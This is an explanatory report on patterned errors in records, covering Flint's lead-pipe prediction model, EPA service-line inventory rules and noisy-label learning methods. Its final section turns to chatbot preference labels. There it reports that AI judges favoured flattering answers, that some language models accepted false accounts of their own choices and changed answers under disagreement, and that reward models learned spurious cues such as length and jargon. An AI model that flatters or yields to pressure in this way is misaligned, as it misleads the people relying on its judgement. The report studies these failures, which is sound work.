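In a separate test on 1,606 homes, the model was right 91.6% of the time. It missed 3% of the hazardous lines and wrongly flagged about 27% of the safe ones. (One passage in the paper swaps these error rates, but only this reading fits its overall accuracy.) More than three-quarters of the checked lines were hazardous. If the error rates stayed the same in a city where 37% were hazardous, about 68% of the flagged lines would be hazardous, compared with about 93% in the test.

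### Checking the hit rates

BlueConduit, a company that grew out of the research, gives a hit rate of about 80% for 2016 and 2017, when it says Flint used the model, and 15% for 2018, when the city relied on an outside consulting firm. A research paper by Abernethy and colleagues reported 81% for the period up to September 2017. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) reported the 15% using public excavation data. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that had sued over Flint's water, also said in *City Misleads Flint Residents* in December 2018 that more than 80% of that year's excavations were at homes with copper pipes.

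The 81% wasn't due to the model alone. Abernethy and colleagues wrote that the model had "less impact" on the choice of homes for replacement than on inspections, because replacements involved harder political and logistical decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), a survey, reports that the city inspected 8,833 homes and replaced lines at 6,228 of them, or about 70%. This lower figure probably has a different denominator. By September 2017, crews had replaced lines at 68% of all the homes they had checked, including those that got only a hydrovac inspection.

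In 2018 the new firm did not use the model's predictions. It made 1,565 excavations in the five precincts where it dug most, and about 130 of them found hazardous lines. It made only 74 excavations in the five precincts with the highest predicted rates, and nearly all of them found hazardous lines. So the low hit rate was not due to a shortage of homes likely to have them.

Webb and colleagues calculate the cost from payments of $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for an excavation that finds a safe line. With a hit rate of r, each replaced line costs

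5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1) dollars,

which is $5,750 at 80% and $22,000 at 15%.

A March 2019 court order required the city to prioritize about 4,000 addresses that the model had selected. Webb and colleagues report that the hit rate then nearly returned to its earlier level. But the city also had to excavate at the remaining eligible homes, those with a water account in or after March 2017. *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) reports 26,106 excavated homes, including 16,370 where the city replaced nothing. These figures are hard to reconcile with BlueConduit's claim that the model prevented thousands of unneeded visits. The model's clearer benefit was that some residents had their lead pipes replaced sooner.

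### Hit rate and the share of hazardous lines found

A programme can have a high hit rate without having found most of the hazardous lines. The table combines figures from Abernethy and colleagues, the court order and NRDC's *Flint Forever Changed the Way America Thinks About Drinking Water*. The last column compares the replacements so far with the almost 11,000 lines that NRDC says crews had removed by the end of the programme.

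| Date | Homes checked | Lines replaced | Replaced as share of homes checked | Approximate share of final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 6,506 | 4,419 | 68% | 40% |
| March 2019 | 21,093 | 8,029 | 38% | 73% |
| October 2020 | 26,106 | 9,736 | 37% | 89% |

In September 2017, when the hit rate was still around 80%, about 60% of the lines that crews would eventually replace were still in the ground. As the programme came closer to checking every eligible home, the share of checked homes with a replaced line fell towards the share of all eligible homes with a hazardous line.

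These totals also contradict BlueConduit's claim that, after 20,000 excavations, Flint had verified hazardous lines at about 50% of homes. The counts for 2019 and 2020 give 38% and 37%. *Getting the Lead Out*, a University of Michigan article about the company, puts the share nearer 40%. Both the company and the article say the old records had suggested only 10% to 20%, which is far too low by any of these figures.

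### Why hits cannot measure misses

Suppose a model flags 1,000 of a city's 10,000 service lines, and excavations find lead in 800 of them, a hit rate of 80%. If 1% of the other 9,000 lines are lead, the model has missed 90 and found 90% of the total. If 20% are lead, it has missed 1,800 and found only 31%. Excavating the flagged lines gives the same results in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them. This is the problem of selective labels again, and a city can address it by digging at a random sample of the unflagged lines. If 60 such digs find no lead, the city can be 95% confident that the model has found at least about 65% of the lead lines. With 300 such digs and no lead, that lower bound rises to about 90%.

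Flint got a test of this kind by accident. The contractor's 2018 excavations were a poor way to find lead, but they covered many homes that the model had rated fairly safe. In the five most excavated precincts, the model had predicted about 300 hazardous lines, and crews found roughly 130. In these precincts, at least, the model had overestimated the danger rather than missed a hidden concentration of lead. A programme that always followed the model would have produced less evidence of this.

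The city later proposed to skip nearly all of the 180 homes in two neighbourhoods, University Park and Smith Village, because its records suggested recent construction and copper lines. The court found that the plot files showed what contractors had planned to install, not what they installed, and that a city spreadsheet marked some materials as "assumed". The model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of the homes. Three of eight earlier excavations there had found a hazardous line. Eight homes are too few for a firm estimate and may not have been a random sample, but the results were enough to cast doubt on the records. The court ordered the city to dig and said the likelihood of finding lead affected only the sequence of the work.

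### US rules for service-line inventories

Federal rules require US water systems to list the material of every service line and check part of the list. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the current version, the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements, in October 2024. Systems had to submit a first inventory that month and must submit an updated one by 1 November 2027. Most have until the end of 2037 to identify the material of every unknown line.

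An EPA fact sheet (2024) explains how a water system checks the lines it lists as non-lead. The system first sets aside lines recorded as installed after the lead ban (19 June 1988 federally, earlier under some local laws), lines already visually inspected at two points, and lines that replaced a hazardous one. It then inspects a random sample of the rest at two points per line, one on each side if ownership is split. Pools of fewer than 1,500 lines require a 20% sample. For larger pools, the required sample rises with pool size from 322 to 384 lines. Most systems must finish by the end of 2034.

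A sample of 384 is the standard size for estimating a percentage to within 5 points with 95% confidence. If none of the 384 lines is lead, the estimate is tighter, with an upper limit of about 0.8%, or nearly 800 lead lines in a pool of 100,000. Small systems get less assurance. In a pool of 100 lines with 12 lead ones, a 20% sample would miss all 12 about 6% of the time.

The check can also miss errors in the records it leaves out. Flint excavated at 100 homes that its records dated to 2000 or later and found lead lines at two of them. Those dates may have been right, since a house can be newer than its service line. A system that assumes a new house has a new line could therefore wrongly exclude an old line from the check. The check also leaves out lines wrongly listed as lead, but crews will discover those errors when they come to replace the lines.

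If the inspections find lead, the system must tell the state which method had produced the wrong entry, and may have to reclassify other lines identified in the same way as unknown. EPA's *Lead and Copper Rule Service Line Inventory and Replacement Policy* (2025), which covers Wyoming and tribal lands in the same EPA region, also tells systems to look for patterns that separate reliable records from unreliable ones, such as a date before which the records are wrong. To search for structured error directly, systems can then draw a separate random sample in each area with a common builder or construction period. But if neither the records nor the first system-wide sample contains any hazardous lines, the policy lets a system classify all remaining lines as non-lead, even if its records are unreliable, so a small district with lead pipes could be missed.

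In August 2026, EPA's *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (2026) encouraged wider use of predictive models, including AI. The agency that enforces the lead pipe rule, usually the state's, must approve the models. The simplest "model" in the guidance is a random sample of the unknown lines. If every sampled line is non-lead, the water system may, with approval, list the rest as non-lead too. States can also accept signed statements from experienced staff. In the guidance's hypothetical example, an operator who has seen over 200 exposed lines and never found lead gets approval, but must still inspect a random 20% of the lines. *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections* (Willson, 2026) reports that environmental activists worry the guidance offers work-arounds that could delay replacements. A water utilities' association is also challenging the rule itself, and a federal court hearing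 was due on 30 September 2026, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026).

### When another dig is worth its cost

An excavation can improve a decision only if one of its possible results would change that decision. In Flint, a $250 hydrovac inspection could prevent a $2,500 excavation at a home with copper pipes. The inspection was worth the money if the chance of copper was above 10%, or about 13% after allowing for failed attempts. Abernethy and colleagues calculate that if 77% of homes have hazardous lines, inspecting every home first lowers the cost per replaced line from $5,747 to $5,325. If an estimated 95% of a street's lines are lead, the crew should skip the inspections and start replacing the lines.

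An excavation is worth much more when many records share the same possible error. Suppose a utility has 200 mains listed as ductile iron and thinks there is a 10% chance that the whole batch is old cast iron. Replacing the batch would cost $1 million, and leaving old cast iron in place would cause $5 million of damage. Without more information, the utility leaves the mains alone, at an expected cost of $500,000. Excavating one main for $1,000 shows which material all 200 are made of. The utility then replaces the batch only if it is cast iron, which lowers the expected cost to $101,000.

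If each main instead has its own independent 10% chance of being cast iron, the same dig identifies the material of only one main and saves an expected $1,000. Structured error can therefore be cheaper to detect than random error, if someone suspects the right group. A second dig adds almost no information when the batch is uniform, but a batch of mixed origin may need dozens of digs.

Random digs among homes that a model rates as safe rarely find lead, so they look wasteful to a manager aiming for a high hit rate. A city can avoid this conflict by funding these digs separately and excluding them from the hit rate. The digs also produce labels that do not depend on the model's choices, which makes them useful for training the next model.

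## Training and deciding with records known to be wrong

An audit can show a utility how often its records are wrong, but it corrects only the records in the sample. The utility still has to train a model on the remaining records or decide what to replace without a model. Methods of accounting for the errors differ mainly in how much the utility must already know about them.

### Correcting the loss with known error rates

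A program trains a model by adjusting it to minimise a total penalty, called the loss. For one pipe, let L1 be the penalty on the model's prediction if the pipe failed, and L0 the penalty if it did not. When a crew forgets to log a failure, the program applies L0 instead of L1 and so penalises the model for correctly predicting a high risk of failure.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), showed how to cancel this effect on average if the miss rate ρ1 and the false-record rate ρ0 are constant and the utility knows both. The program replaces the usual penalties with

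recorded failure: [(1 − ρ0) L1 − ρ1 L0] ÷ (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

no recorded failure: [(1 − ρ1) L0 − ρ0 L1] ÷ (1 − ρ0 − ρ1).

A pipe that really failed has a recorded failure with probability 1 − ρ1 and none with probability ρ1. When we average the two penalties with those weights, the L0 terms cancel and the L1 terms add up to L1, the penalty that a correct record would have given. For an intact pipe, the average also equals the penalty from a correct record. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased, and with enough records, training with it leads to the same model as training on the true labels.

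These penalties increase variance. Both are divided by 1 − ρ0 − ρ1, which approaches zero as the sum of the two rates approaches one. If both rates are 10%, one wrong label changes a pipe's penalty by 1.25 times the difference between L1 and L0. If both are 45%, it changes the penalty by ten times that difference, and the variance due to label errors is about 176 times as large as at 10%. Natarajan and his co-authors' guarantee on the trained model's error also weakens as the divisor shrinks.

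Methods corrected for wrong labels reached over 88% accuracy in their developers' tests on artificial data with 40% of the labels corrupted. *Robust Deep Ordinal Regression Under Label Noise* (2019) applied the idea to ordered grades, like the condition classes of sewers. The correction still worked well when the error rates were only approximate, but the results suggested that it needs comparatively large samples.

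Small mistakes in the assumed error rates matter more when failures are rare. Minimising the corrected loss amounts to estimating a pipe's risk as (r − ρ0) ÷ (1 − ρ0 − ρ1), where r is the recorded failure probability, ρ0 is the false-record rate and ρ1 is the miss rate. With a miss rate of 20% and a false-record rate of 1%, a pipe with a true risk of 1% has a recorded risk of 1.79%, and the formula recovers the 1%. If the utility instead assumes a false-record rate of 1.5%, the estimate drops to 0.4%, and if it assumes 2%, the estimate is negative.

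Error rates that are the same for every pipe do not change the ranking, so this correction mainly fixes the probabilities. It can fix the ranking only when the error rates differ between pipes. Menon and colleagues extended the corrected loss to that case, but their version requires both error rates for every kind of pipe. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need for known rates a bottleneck in practice and proposes a loss that does not require them.

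### Learning from recorded failures and unlabelled pipes

If false records are negligible, the log consists of confirmed failures and a large remainder in which most pipes were sound and some failed without a record. Researchers call training on such data learning from positive and unlabelled data. According to the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), most methods assume that positives are "selected completely at random", meaning that every real failure has the same probability c of being recorded. The probability of a recorded failure is then c times the probability of a real one, so dividing by c gives the true probability.

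The log alone is not enough to determine c. Methods that estimate c from the data commonly assume that the outcome is certain for some kind of case, as *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) explains. That may be reasonable when the outcome is pipe material, but no kind of main is certain to break this year. In the earlier network of 10,000 segments, where all 84 missing reports concern old pipes, the highest recorded failure rate is 1%, for the newer segments. Such a method would estimate c at 1% and the newer segments' yearly failure rate at 100%. The same paper mentions a safer method, labeling a small random sample.

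*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) lets the capture probability vary with the features. For each recorded failure with capture probability c, the method counts 1/c failures and subtracts 1/c − 1 cases from the non-failures. Among the 2,000 old segments, 16 have a recorded failure, with a capture probability of 0.16. Each counts as 6.25 failures, which makes 100 failures in total, and subtracting 84 from the 1,984 apparent non-failures leaves 1,900. Both totals are correct. The method is the same as the corrected loss with no false records and a separate miss rate for each kind of pipe.

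The next table divides the recorded rates in this network by different capture probabilities.

| Capture probability used | Old segments | Newer segments |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.53 for all segments | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.16 for old, 1 for newer (the true values) | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 for old, 1 for newer | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.08 for old, 1 for newer | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The log contains 96 of the 180 failures, so the average capture probability is 0.53. Dividing every segment's risk by this average restores the correct total but doesn't change the ranking, so the newer segments still come first. Estimating capture probability separately for old and newer segments corrects the ranking even when the estimates are rough. If the newer segments have complete records, any estimate below 0.8 for the old ones puts them first. Calibration requires more accurate estimates. If an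 audit put the old segments' capture probability at 0.24, a utility that replaces every segment with a risk above 4% would leave them in place.

A small audit may be enough to rank segments. Suppose an independent check finds 25 failures on old segments, and the log contains 4 of them. The log then records an estimated 16% of failures on old segments, with a 95% interval from about 4.5% to 36%. Ignoring chance variation in the recorded rate, the true failure rate is between about 2% and 18%. That range is too wide for planning a repair budget, but all of it is above 1%.

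### Tests of capture corrections

Bekker and colleagues tested their method on eight data sets in which they hid some of the positive labels. The chance of keeping a label, or capture probability, ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and depended on attributes they had added to the data. Their method estimated the capture probabilities and the classifier together, and it ranked cases significantly better than no correction or two methods that assumed a constant capture probability. However, the researchers gave their method the list of attributes that determined the capture probability, which was an advantage. Positives also made up 11% to 55% of the cases, far more than failures do in a year of pipe records.

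Uncorrected models sometimes did better than the constant-capture methods. Bekker and co-authors argue that this happens because those methods are designed to predict the right number of positives. If they predict the wrong cases, they add false alarms and still miss the real positives, whereas an uncorrected model only misses them.

A wrong error model can also make a correct ranking wrong. Suppose the 84 missing failures are spread proportionally across old and newer segments, so the old ones correctly rank first, with a recorded failure rate of 2.7% against 0.5% for newer ones. The utility then corrects its records using an audit from another city, where crews logged every failure on old pipes but only 16% of those on newer ones. The corrected rates are 2.7% for old segments and 3.4% for newer ones. If the utility has the budget to replace 2,000 segments, it now chooses newer ones and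 avoids 20 failures a year instead of 100.

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether capture is constant or varies. The test generates artificial labels with constant capture to estimate how its statistic behaves in that case. It could not distinguish the two possibilities in the pipe example, because a constant capture probability could produce the same log.

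### Adding a verified sample to the full records

A utility with no model of its errors can still use a random sample of verified cases. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) sets out a general way to do this, and Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give a simple version for averages:

estimate = average cheap label over all cases + average of (true label − cheap label) over the verified cases.

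The label available for every segment is usually a model's prediction, but it can also be the record itself. Suppose the utility finds out what happened last year to 1,000 randomly chosen segments. It finds 20 failures, 11 of which are in the log. The failure rate in the whole log is 0.96%, and the 9 failures missing from the log in the sample add 0.9%. The resulting estimate is 1.86%, slightly closer to the true 1.8% than the 2% from the sample alone.

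The formula also reduces the expected standard error from about 0.42 to 0.29 percentage points. Without the records, the utility would have to check roughly twice as many segments to get the same precision. Nearly all of the gain comes from the newer segments, whose records are complete. The old segments most need better information, but their records are unreliable and add little. For these segments alone, about 200 of which would be in the sample, the standard error falls only from 1.5 to 1.4 points.

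The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the cheap labels are, as long as the verified cases are a random sample and any prediction model was trained on other data. Song and her co-authors tested both conditions on house prices predicted from satellite images. When they used the same data for training and estimation, the confidence intervals were too narrow. When the chance of observing a price depended on the price itself, every method gave biased results, including an analysis of the observed prices alone. A utility that mainly verifies pipes that have failed has the same sampling problem.

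Inaccurate unverified labels can also make an unbiased estimate less precise. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that reduces their influence when they agree poorly with the verified labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proved that with small samples this does not always improve on using the verified labels alone, as *PPI++* claims, because the weight has to be estimated from the same few labels. For the method to help with normally distributed data, the correlation between unverified and true labels must exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of verified cases, which is 0.1 for 102 cases and 0.2 for 27. Estimation is even harder when failures are rare. If 1.8% of segments fail, a sample of 20 has about a 70% chance of containing no failures, and it then gives no indication of how many failures are missing from the log.

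A utility can plan such a check with *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which gives formulas for the number of verified labels needed alongside a fixed set of predictions. According to the paper, planners who treat predictions as verified labels will choose too small a sample.

### Error rates that vary from case to case

Prediction-powered inference estimates averages and the effects of features, but a utility also wants a score for each pipe. Zhu, Zhang and Ren developed a method for training a classifier when the error rates may depend on the features. It estimates the error rates ρ1(x) and ρ0(x) from the small verified sample, and r(x) from the large unreliable one. A case is more likely positive than not exactly when r(x) is above ½ − ½(ρ1(x) − ρ0(x)). The method labels a case positive if the estimate of r(x) is clearly above this cut-off and negative if it is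 clearly below. Experts label the doubtful cases, or the method draws their labels at random, using the estimated probability of each label, and redraws them on every pass through the data.

The researchers tested the method on 26,684 chest X-rays, 12.6% of which had a wrong automatic label for signs of pneumonia. They used the automatic labels for 70% of the images and radiologists' labels for another 10%, and kept the remaining 20% for testing. The table shows AUC, which measures ranking, and F1, which combines precision and recall at a fixed cut-off.

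| Training labels | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Verified sample only | 0.504 | 0.815 |
| Automatic labels only | 0.373 | 0.863 |
| Both, random labels for doubtful cases | 0.565 | 0.860 |
| Both, expert labels for doubtful cases | 0.572 | 0.867 |
| Correct labels for the large sample | 0.574 | 0.870 |

The correction greatly improved the yes-or-no decisions but hardly changed the ranking, which the model had already learned fairly well from the automatic labels. These results assume constant error rates, but the researchers report similar results with varying rates.

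In one of their simulations, the correction did harm. With 100 features, 5,000 unreliable labels and 1,000 verified ones, the version without further expert labels had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.80 for training on the verified cases alone. The correction has to estimate only two numbers from the verified sample when error rates are constant, but two functions of the features when they vary, and 1,000 cases may be too few for that. Adding expert labels for the doubtful cases raised F1 to 0.86.

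The method would suit pipe materials or condition grades better than yearly failures. None of the 10,000 segments has more than a 5% chance of failing, so with accurate estimates the program would label them all "no failure" with high confidence.

### The case for ignoring the errors

A utility with no verified data may do just as well by training on the records as they are. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, proved that when error rates depend on the features and only the faulty labels are available, no method can do much better in the worst case than one that ignores the errors. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion.

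In experiments on images, Zhu, Gangrade and their co-authors took a network that had learned to represent images without labels and fitted a simple classifier to its output. On CIFAR-100 with human labelling errors, the classifier reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the best of four specialised methods. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, it reached 95.7%, slightly below the best specialised method's 96.3%. Training a whole network on the faulty labels did worse, because the network memorised the errors.

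Correcting labels without outside information has brought smaller gains. Fan and Li found that a model can reproduce the errors it is supposed to correct, so they scored the reliability of each proposed correction and each original label separately. This raised the accuracy of three existing methods on human errors by an average of 0.5 to 0.6 points.

The theory of ignoring errors defines success as the share of correct yes-or-no answers, so it is a poor guide for choosing which pipes to replace. In the reversed log, the best guess for every segment is "no failure", with or without the missing reports. By that standard the errors are harmless, even though they put the wrong 2,000 segments at the top of the replacement list.

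### Keeping "unknown" and reporting a range

A utility that cannot correct a value can at least mark it as unknown. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) describes data in which a label can be positive, negative or unknown, and training that leaves the unknown labels out of the loss. The model is then not trained to treat an uninspected sewer as a sound one. This does not make the inspected sewers representative of the whole network, so the problem of selective labels remains.

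For a feature such as material, "unknown" can be its own category, which avoids a falsely reassuring entry like the one at San Bruno. But if crews fill in the material only when a pipe fails, the pipes still marked "unknown" will be the ones that have not failed, and the model will associate missing data with safety. To avoid this, the utility should train the model on the value each field had before the failure.

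When error rates are uncertain, engineers need to compute several rankings instead of one. Suppose the recorded failure rates are 0.8% for old segments and 1% for newer ones, and engineers believe that crews log between 10% and 50% of failures on the old segments and between 70% and 100% on the newer ones. The true rates are then 1.6% to 8% for the old segments and 1% to 1.4% for the newer ones, so the old segments always rank first. If crews might log up to 90% of failures on the old segments, the order is no longer certain. The engineers have to vary the two logging probabilities separately, because using the same probability for all pipes would produce the same ranking every time and make it look more certain than it is.

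If there are many groups of pipes, the utility can draw a few hundred combinations of plausible error rates and count how often each segment appears on the replacement list. It can replace the segments that always appear, and inspect those that appear for only some combinations before relying on their scores.

### Assuming the worst credible value

US pipeline rules assume that unverified material is weak. For the pipe at San Bruno, the default strength and joint factor give a pressure limit far below the one PG&E used, so applying them would have forced the company to reduce the pressure or establish what the pipe was made of. The burden falls on the operator that lacks the records, which gives it a reason to investigate.

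When a utility ranks pipes for replacement, assuming the worst credible material for unknown pipes can delay the replacement of others that are more likely to fail. PG&E made this objection, and a simple example supports it. Suppose a utility has 200 mains that it knows are cast iron, which fail at a rate of 5% a year, and 800 mains of unknown material. Of the unknown mains, 80 are also cast iron and 720 are ductile iron, which fail at 1%, so the average rate for the unknown mains is 1.4%. The worst credible material is an early type of cast iron that fails at 6%. If the utility assigns 6% to every unknown main and can afford 200 replacements, it will spend its whole budget on unknown mains. That would avoid an average of 2.8 failures a year, compared with 10 if it replaced the mains it knows are cast iron.

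The average of 1.4% is therefore better than the worst case for ranking, if the utility can estimate that average from a random sample. The worst case makes more sense for a safety limit on a single pipe, where a failure could kill people and a cautious limit doesn't reduce the protection of other pipes.

The closest thing to a field test compares Atmos's risk scores with hazardous leaks in Jackson, Mississippi, but it does not isolate the effect of the extra weight the model gave to missing installation years.

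Once the utility in the example has replaced its known cast iron, inspecting the unknown mains is a better use of money than replacing them unchecked. If a check costs a twentieth as much as a replacement, checking all 800 unknown mains costs as much as 40 replacements and identifies the 80 made of cast iron. Replacing those 80 brings the total cost to that of 120 replacements and avoids 4 failures a year. Replacing 200 unknown mains without checking them would cost two-thirds more and avoid only 2.8 failures a year.

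## Patterned mistakes in human and AI preference labels

Developers train chatbots on judgements, made by people or AI models, of which of two answers is better. These judgements are harder to check than a utility's record of what a main is made of, which the utility can verify by digging up the pipe. Like the utility's records, they can be wrong in patterned ways, and an AI system trained on them may learn the pattern instead of learning to give good answers.

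### From choices to scores

To collect preference labels, a developer shows an annotator a question with two answers and records which one the annotator picks. The developer then uses many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores, s(A) and s(B), into a probability:

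chance that an annotator picks A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the formula gives to the recorded choice, so it is 0.13 if that chance is 88% and 2.13 if it is 12%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

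The parts correspond to those of an asset risk model.

| Asset records | Preference data |
|---|---|
| True condition of a pipe | Which answer is really better |
| Recorded failure or grade | The annotator's recorded choice |
| Age, material, district | Length, format, tone |
| Risk score | Reward |
| Choosing which pipes to replace | Choosing which answers to reinforce |

Suppose answer A deserves a lead of two points, so 88% of careful annotators would pick it. If a software fault reverses 10% of all choices at random, A's recorded share falls to 80% and its fitted lead to 1.4 points, but A still comes first. Suppose instead that hurried annotators favour longer answers, as if length were worth one extra point. A short answer that deserves a lead of half a point then falls half a point behind, and its share of the choices drops from 62% to 38%. Collecting more of the same data would not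 help, as with the pipe records.

### Top marks for bad answers in UltraFeedback

AI judges can produce preference labels far more cheaply than people. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a data set of these labels that developers have widely used to train open chatbots. It covers about 64,000 prompts and 17 models, with about four answers per prompt, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The data also include a written critique and an overall score for each answer.

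Staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the examples by score and read those at the top. Some answers were plainly bad and had highly negative critiques, yet their overall score was 10, the highest possible. The staff soon found hundreds of such cases, reported a bug and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. They could find the error because each record gave the judgement both as a number and as text, and only the number was wrong. A developer who looked only at the scores would have taken these answers for the best in the collection.

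While working on a fix, Argilla built a new version of the data that ranked answers by the average of the four ratings instead of the overall score. This changed the preferred answer in about half of the cases. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) attributes a change of this size to the scoring bug, but Argilla's figures do not support that. Even if each of the 2,000 faulty examples belonged to a different prompt, they would affect only about 3% of the prompts. Nearly all the changes must therefore come from the new ranking rule, since two rules can pick different winners from four answers even when neither is faulty.

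Argilla trained a chatbot, Notus, on the new version. Notus did better than Zephyr, a similar chatbot trained with the overall scores, on one benchmark and about equally well on another. Because Argilla changed the ranking rule as well as avoiding the faulty scores, the comparison cannot show how much harm the bug did. Argilla left open which rule would work better on repaired data.

### Choice blindness

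Human annotators make mistakes that are harder to spot than a score of 10 beside a harsh critique. Wu tested whether people notice when someone else reverses their choice, using a method that psychologists first applied to choices between photographs of faces. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, Wu used the next page to present the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and ask them to explain why it was better.

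The participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of their swaps. In 42 of the missed swaps, they justified the substituted answer by citing its content. For a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then praised a substitute that described Lucifer as a planet, calling it specific and accurate. In another 69 cases, the explanation matched the participant's original choice, so they still remembered something of it. The other 71 explanations were too vague to match to either answer.

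The experiment suggests that asking annotators to review or explain their choices is a weak check on the labels. It does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because a real labelling platform would have recorded the first click, which was the participant's own choice, and many platforms keep both answers on the screen. Choices also varied between people, and participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

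Wu gave a similar test to 15 language models from 2024 and 2025. After each model had chosen an answer and given reasons, the experimenter calmly referred to the other answer as its choice. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Some models relied on rereading their own reasons to catch it. When the first reply contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, though six models still caught nearly every false statement.

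Open disagreement had a much larger effect. The typical model changed its choice in 91% of cases when the experimenter described that choice correctly but called the other answer much better. Replacing human judges with AI therefore removes one source of error but can add another, especially if the AI can see what a user or developer hopes to hear.

### Random and targeted swaps

Wu then trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels, using a dataset of about 161,000 human choices published by the AI company Anthropic. The table shows the results for the smaller of two models (86 million parameters). The last column compares this model's ranking of each test pair with that of a model trained on the original labels.

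| Labels swapped at random | Loss of accuracy (points) | Test pairs ranked the other way |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Accuracy fell only slightly at 10% because the changes mostly cancelled out. About 6% of the test pairs went from right to wrong, and about 5% went from wrong to right. The test labels are themselves unreliable, so some of these "right" rankings may be mistakes.

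The reward margin, the average amount by which the preferred answer outscores the rejected one, shrank faster than accuracy. It halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and when 33% were wrong for a model with 2 billion parameters. In theory, the margin for close pairs should halve at 25%, because swapping a share f of labels at random multiplies a small margin by about 1 − 2f. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a developer who monitored it alone could miss a large loss of calibration, which would show up in the margin.

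Random errors in the labels also strengthened the link between an answer's length and its score. The correlation was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels contained no information about quality, but longer answers still tended to rank higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu ran two more tests with 30% of the labels swapped, choosing the pairs with the largest margins in one and the smallest in the other. Swapping the large-margin pairs reversed the smaller model's ranking of 23% of the test pairs, hardly more than random swaps did. Swapping the small-margin pairs reversed 40% and nearly eliminated the reward margin in both models. Wu concludes that structured corruption is far more damaging than uniform noise, but this was true only of the small-margin swaps.

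The result is also hard to reconcile with Oyen and colleagues' experiments on artificial data points, in which mislabelling the clearest cases did the most harm. The two experiments used very different data, and neither result should serve as a general rule. Wu's result would be worrying if it holds for other preference data, because annotators are most likely to be unsure about close pairs. In the tests of AI judges, the models were more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their original preference was weak.

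### Lists, length and jargon

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested which features reward models favour. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to add a list format, extra length, jargon, flattery or vagueness, producing pairs that differed mainly in one feature. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39% of cases on average.

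Reward models could strongly favour a feature and still mostly agree with people. They gave the higher score to the answer with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists too, so the two disagreed in only about 15% of cases. The reward models favoured longer answers less often, in 60% of pairs, but disagreed with people more. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority human judgement more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

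The researchers looked for the origin of these tendencies in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair used a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. Across the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's.

A reward model can learn to favor the wrong feature even when every training label is correct. If experts write better answers and also use more jargon, annotators can correctly choose those answers without liking the jargon. The labels do not include the reason for each choice, so the model may attribute part of the effect of expertise to jargon. Similarly, if cast-iron pipes tend to be older, a pipe model can attribute part of the effect of age to cast iron. Checking labels one at a time would not reveal the mistake,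 but pairs of answers that differ in a single feature can.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial AI models as judges that compared answers directly. The models favoured the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

### The annotator's state

An annotator's judgement could also change during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but have no data from annotators, and the evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mostly from content moderation, a related job.

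Their calculation shows why even a modest effect could matter. Suppose 20% of labels come from annotators under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. If the two answers would otherwise be equally popular, the validating one is chosen 53% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model would then give it a score 0.12 higher. Hiring more annotators who work under the same conditions would not remove this difference.

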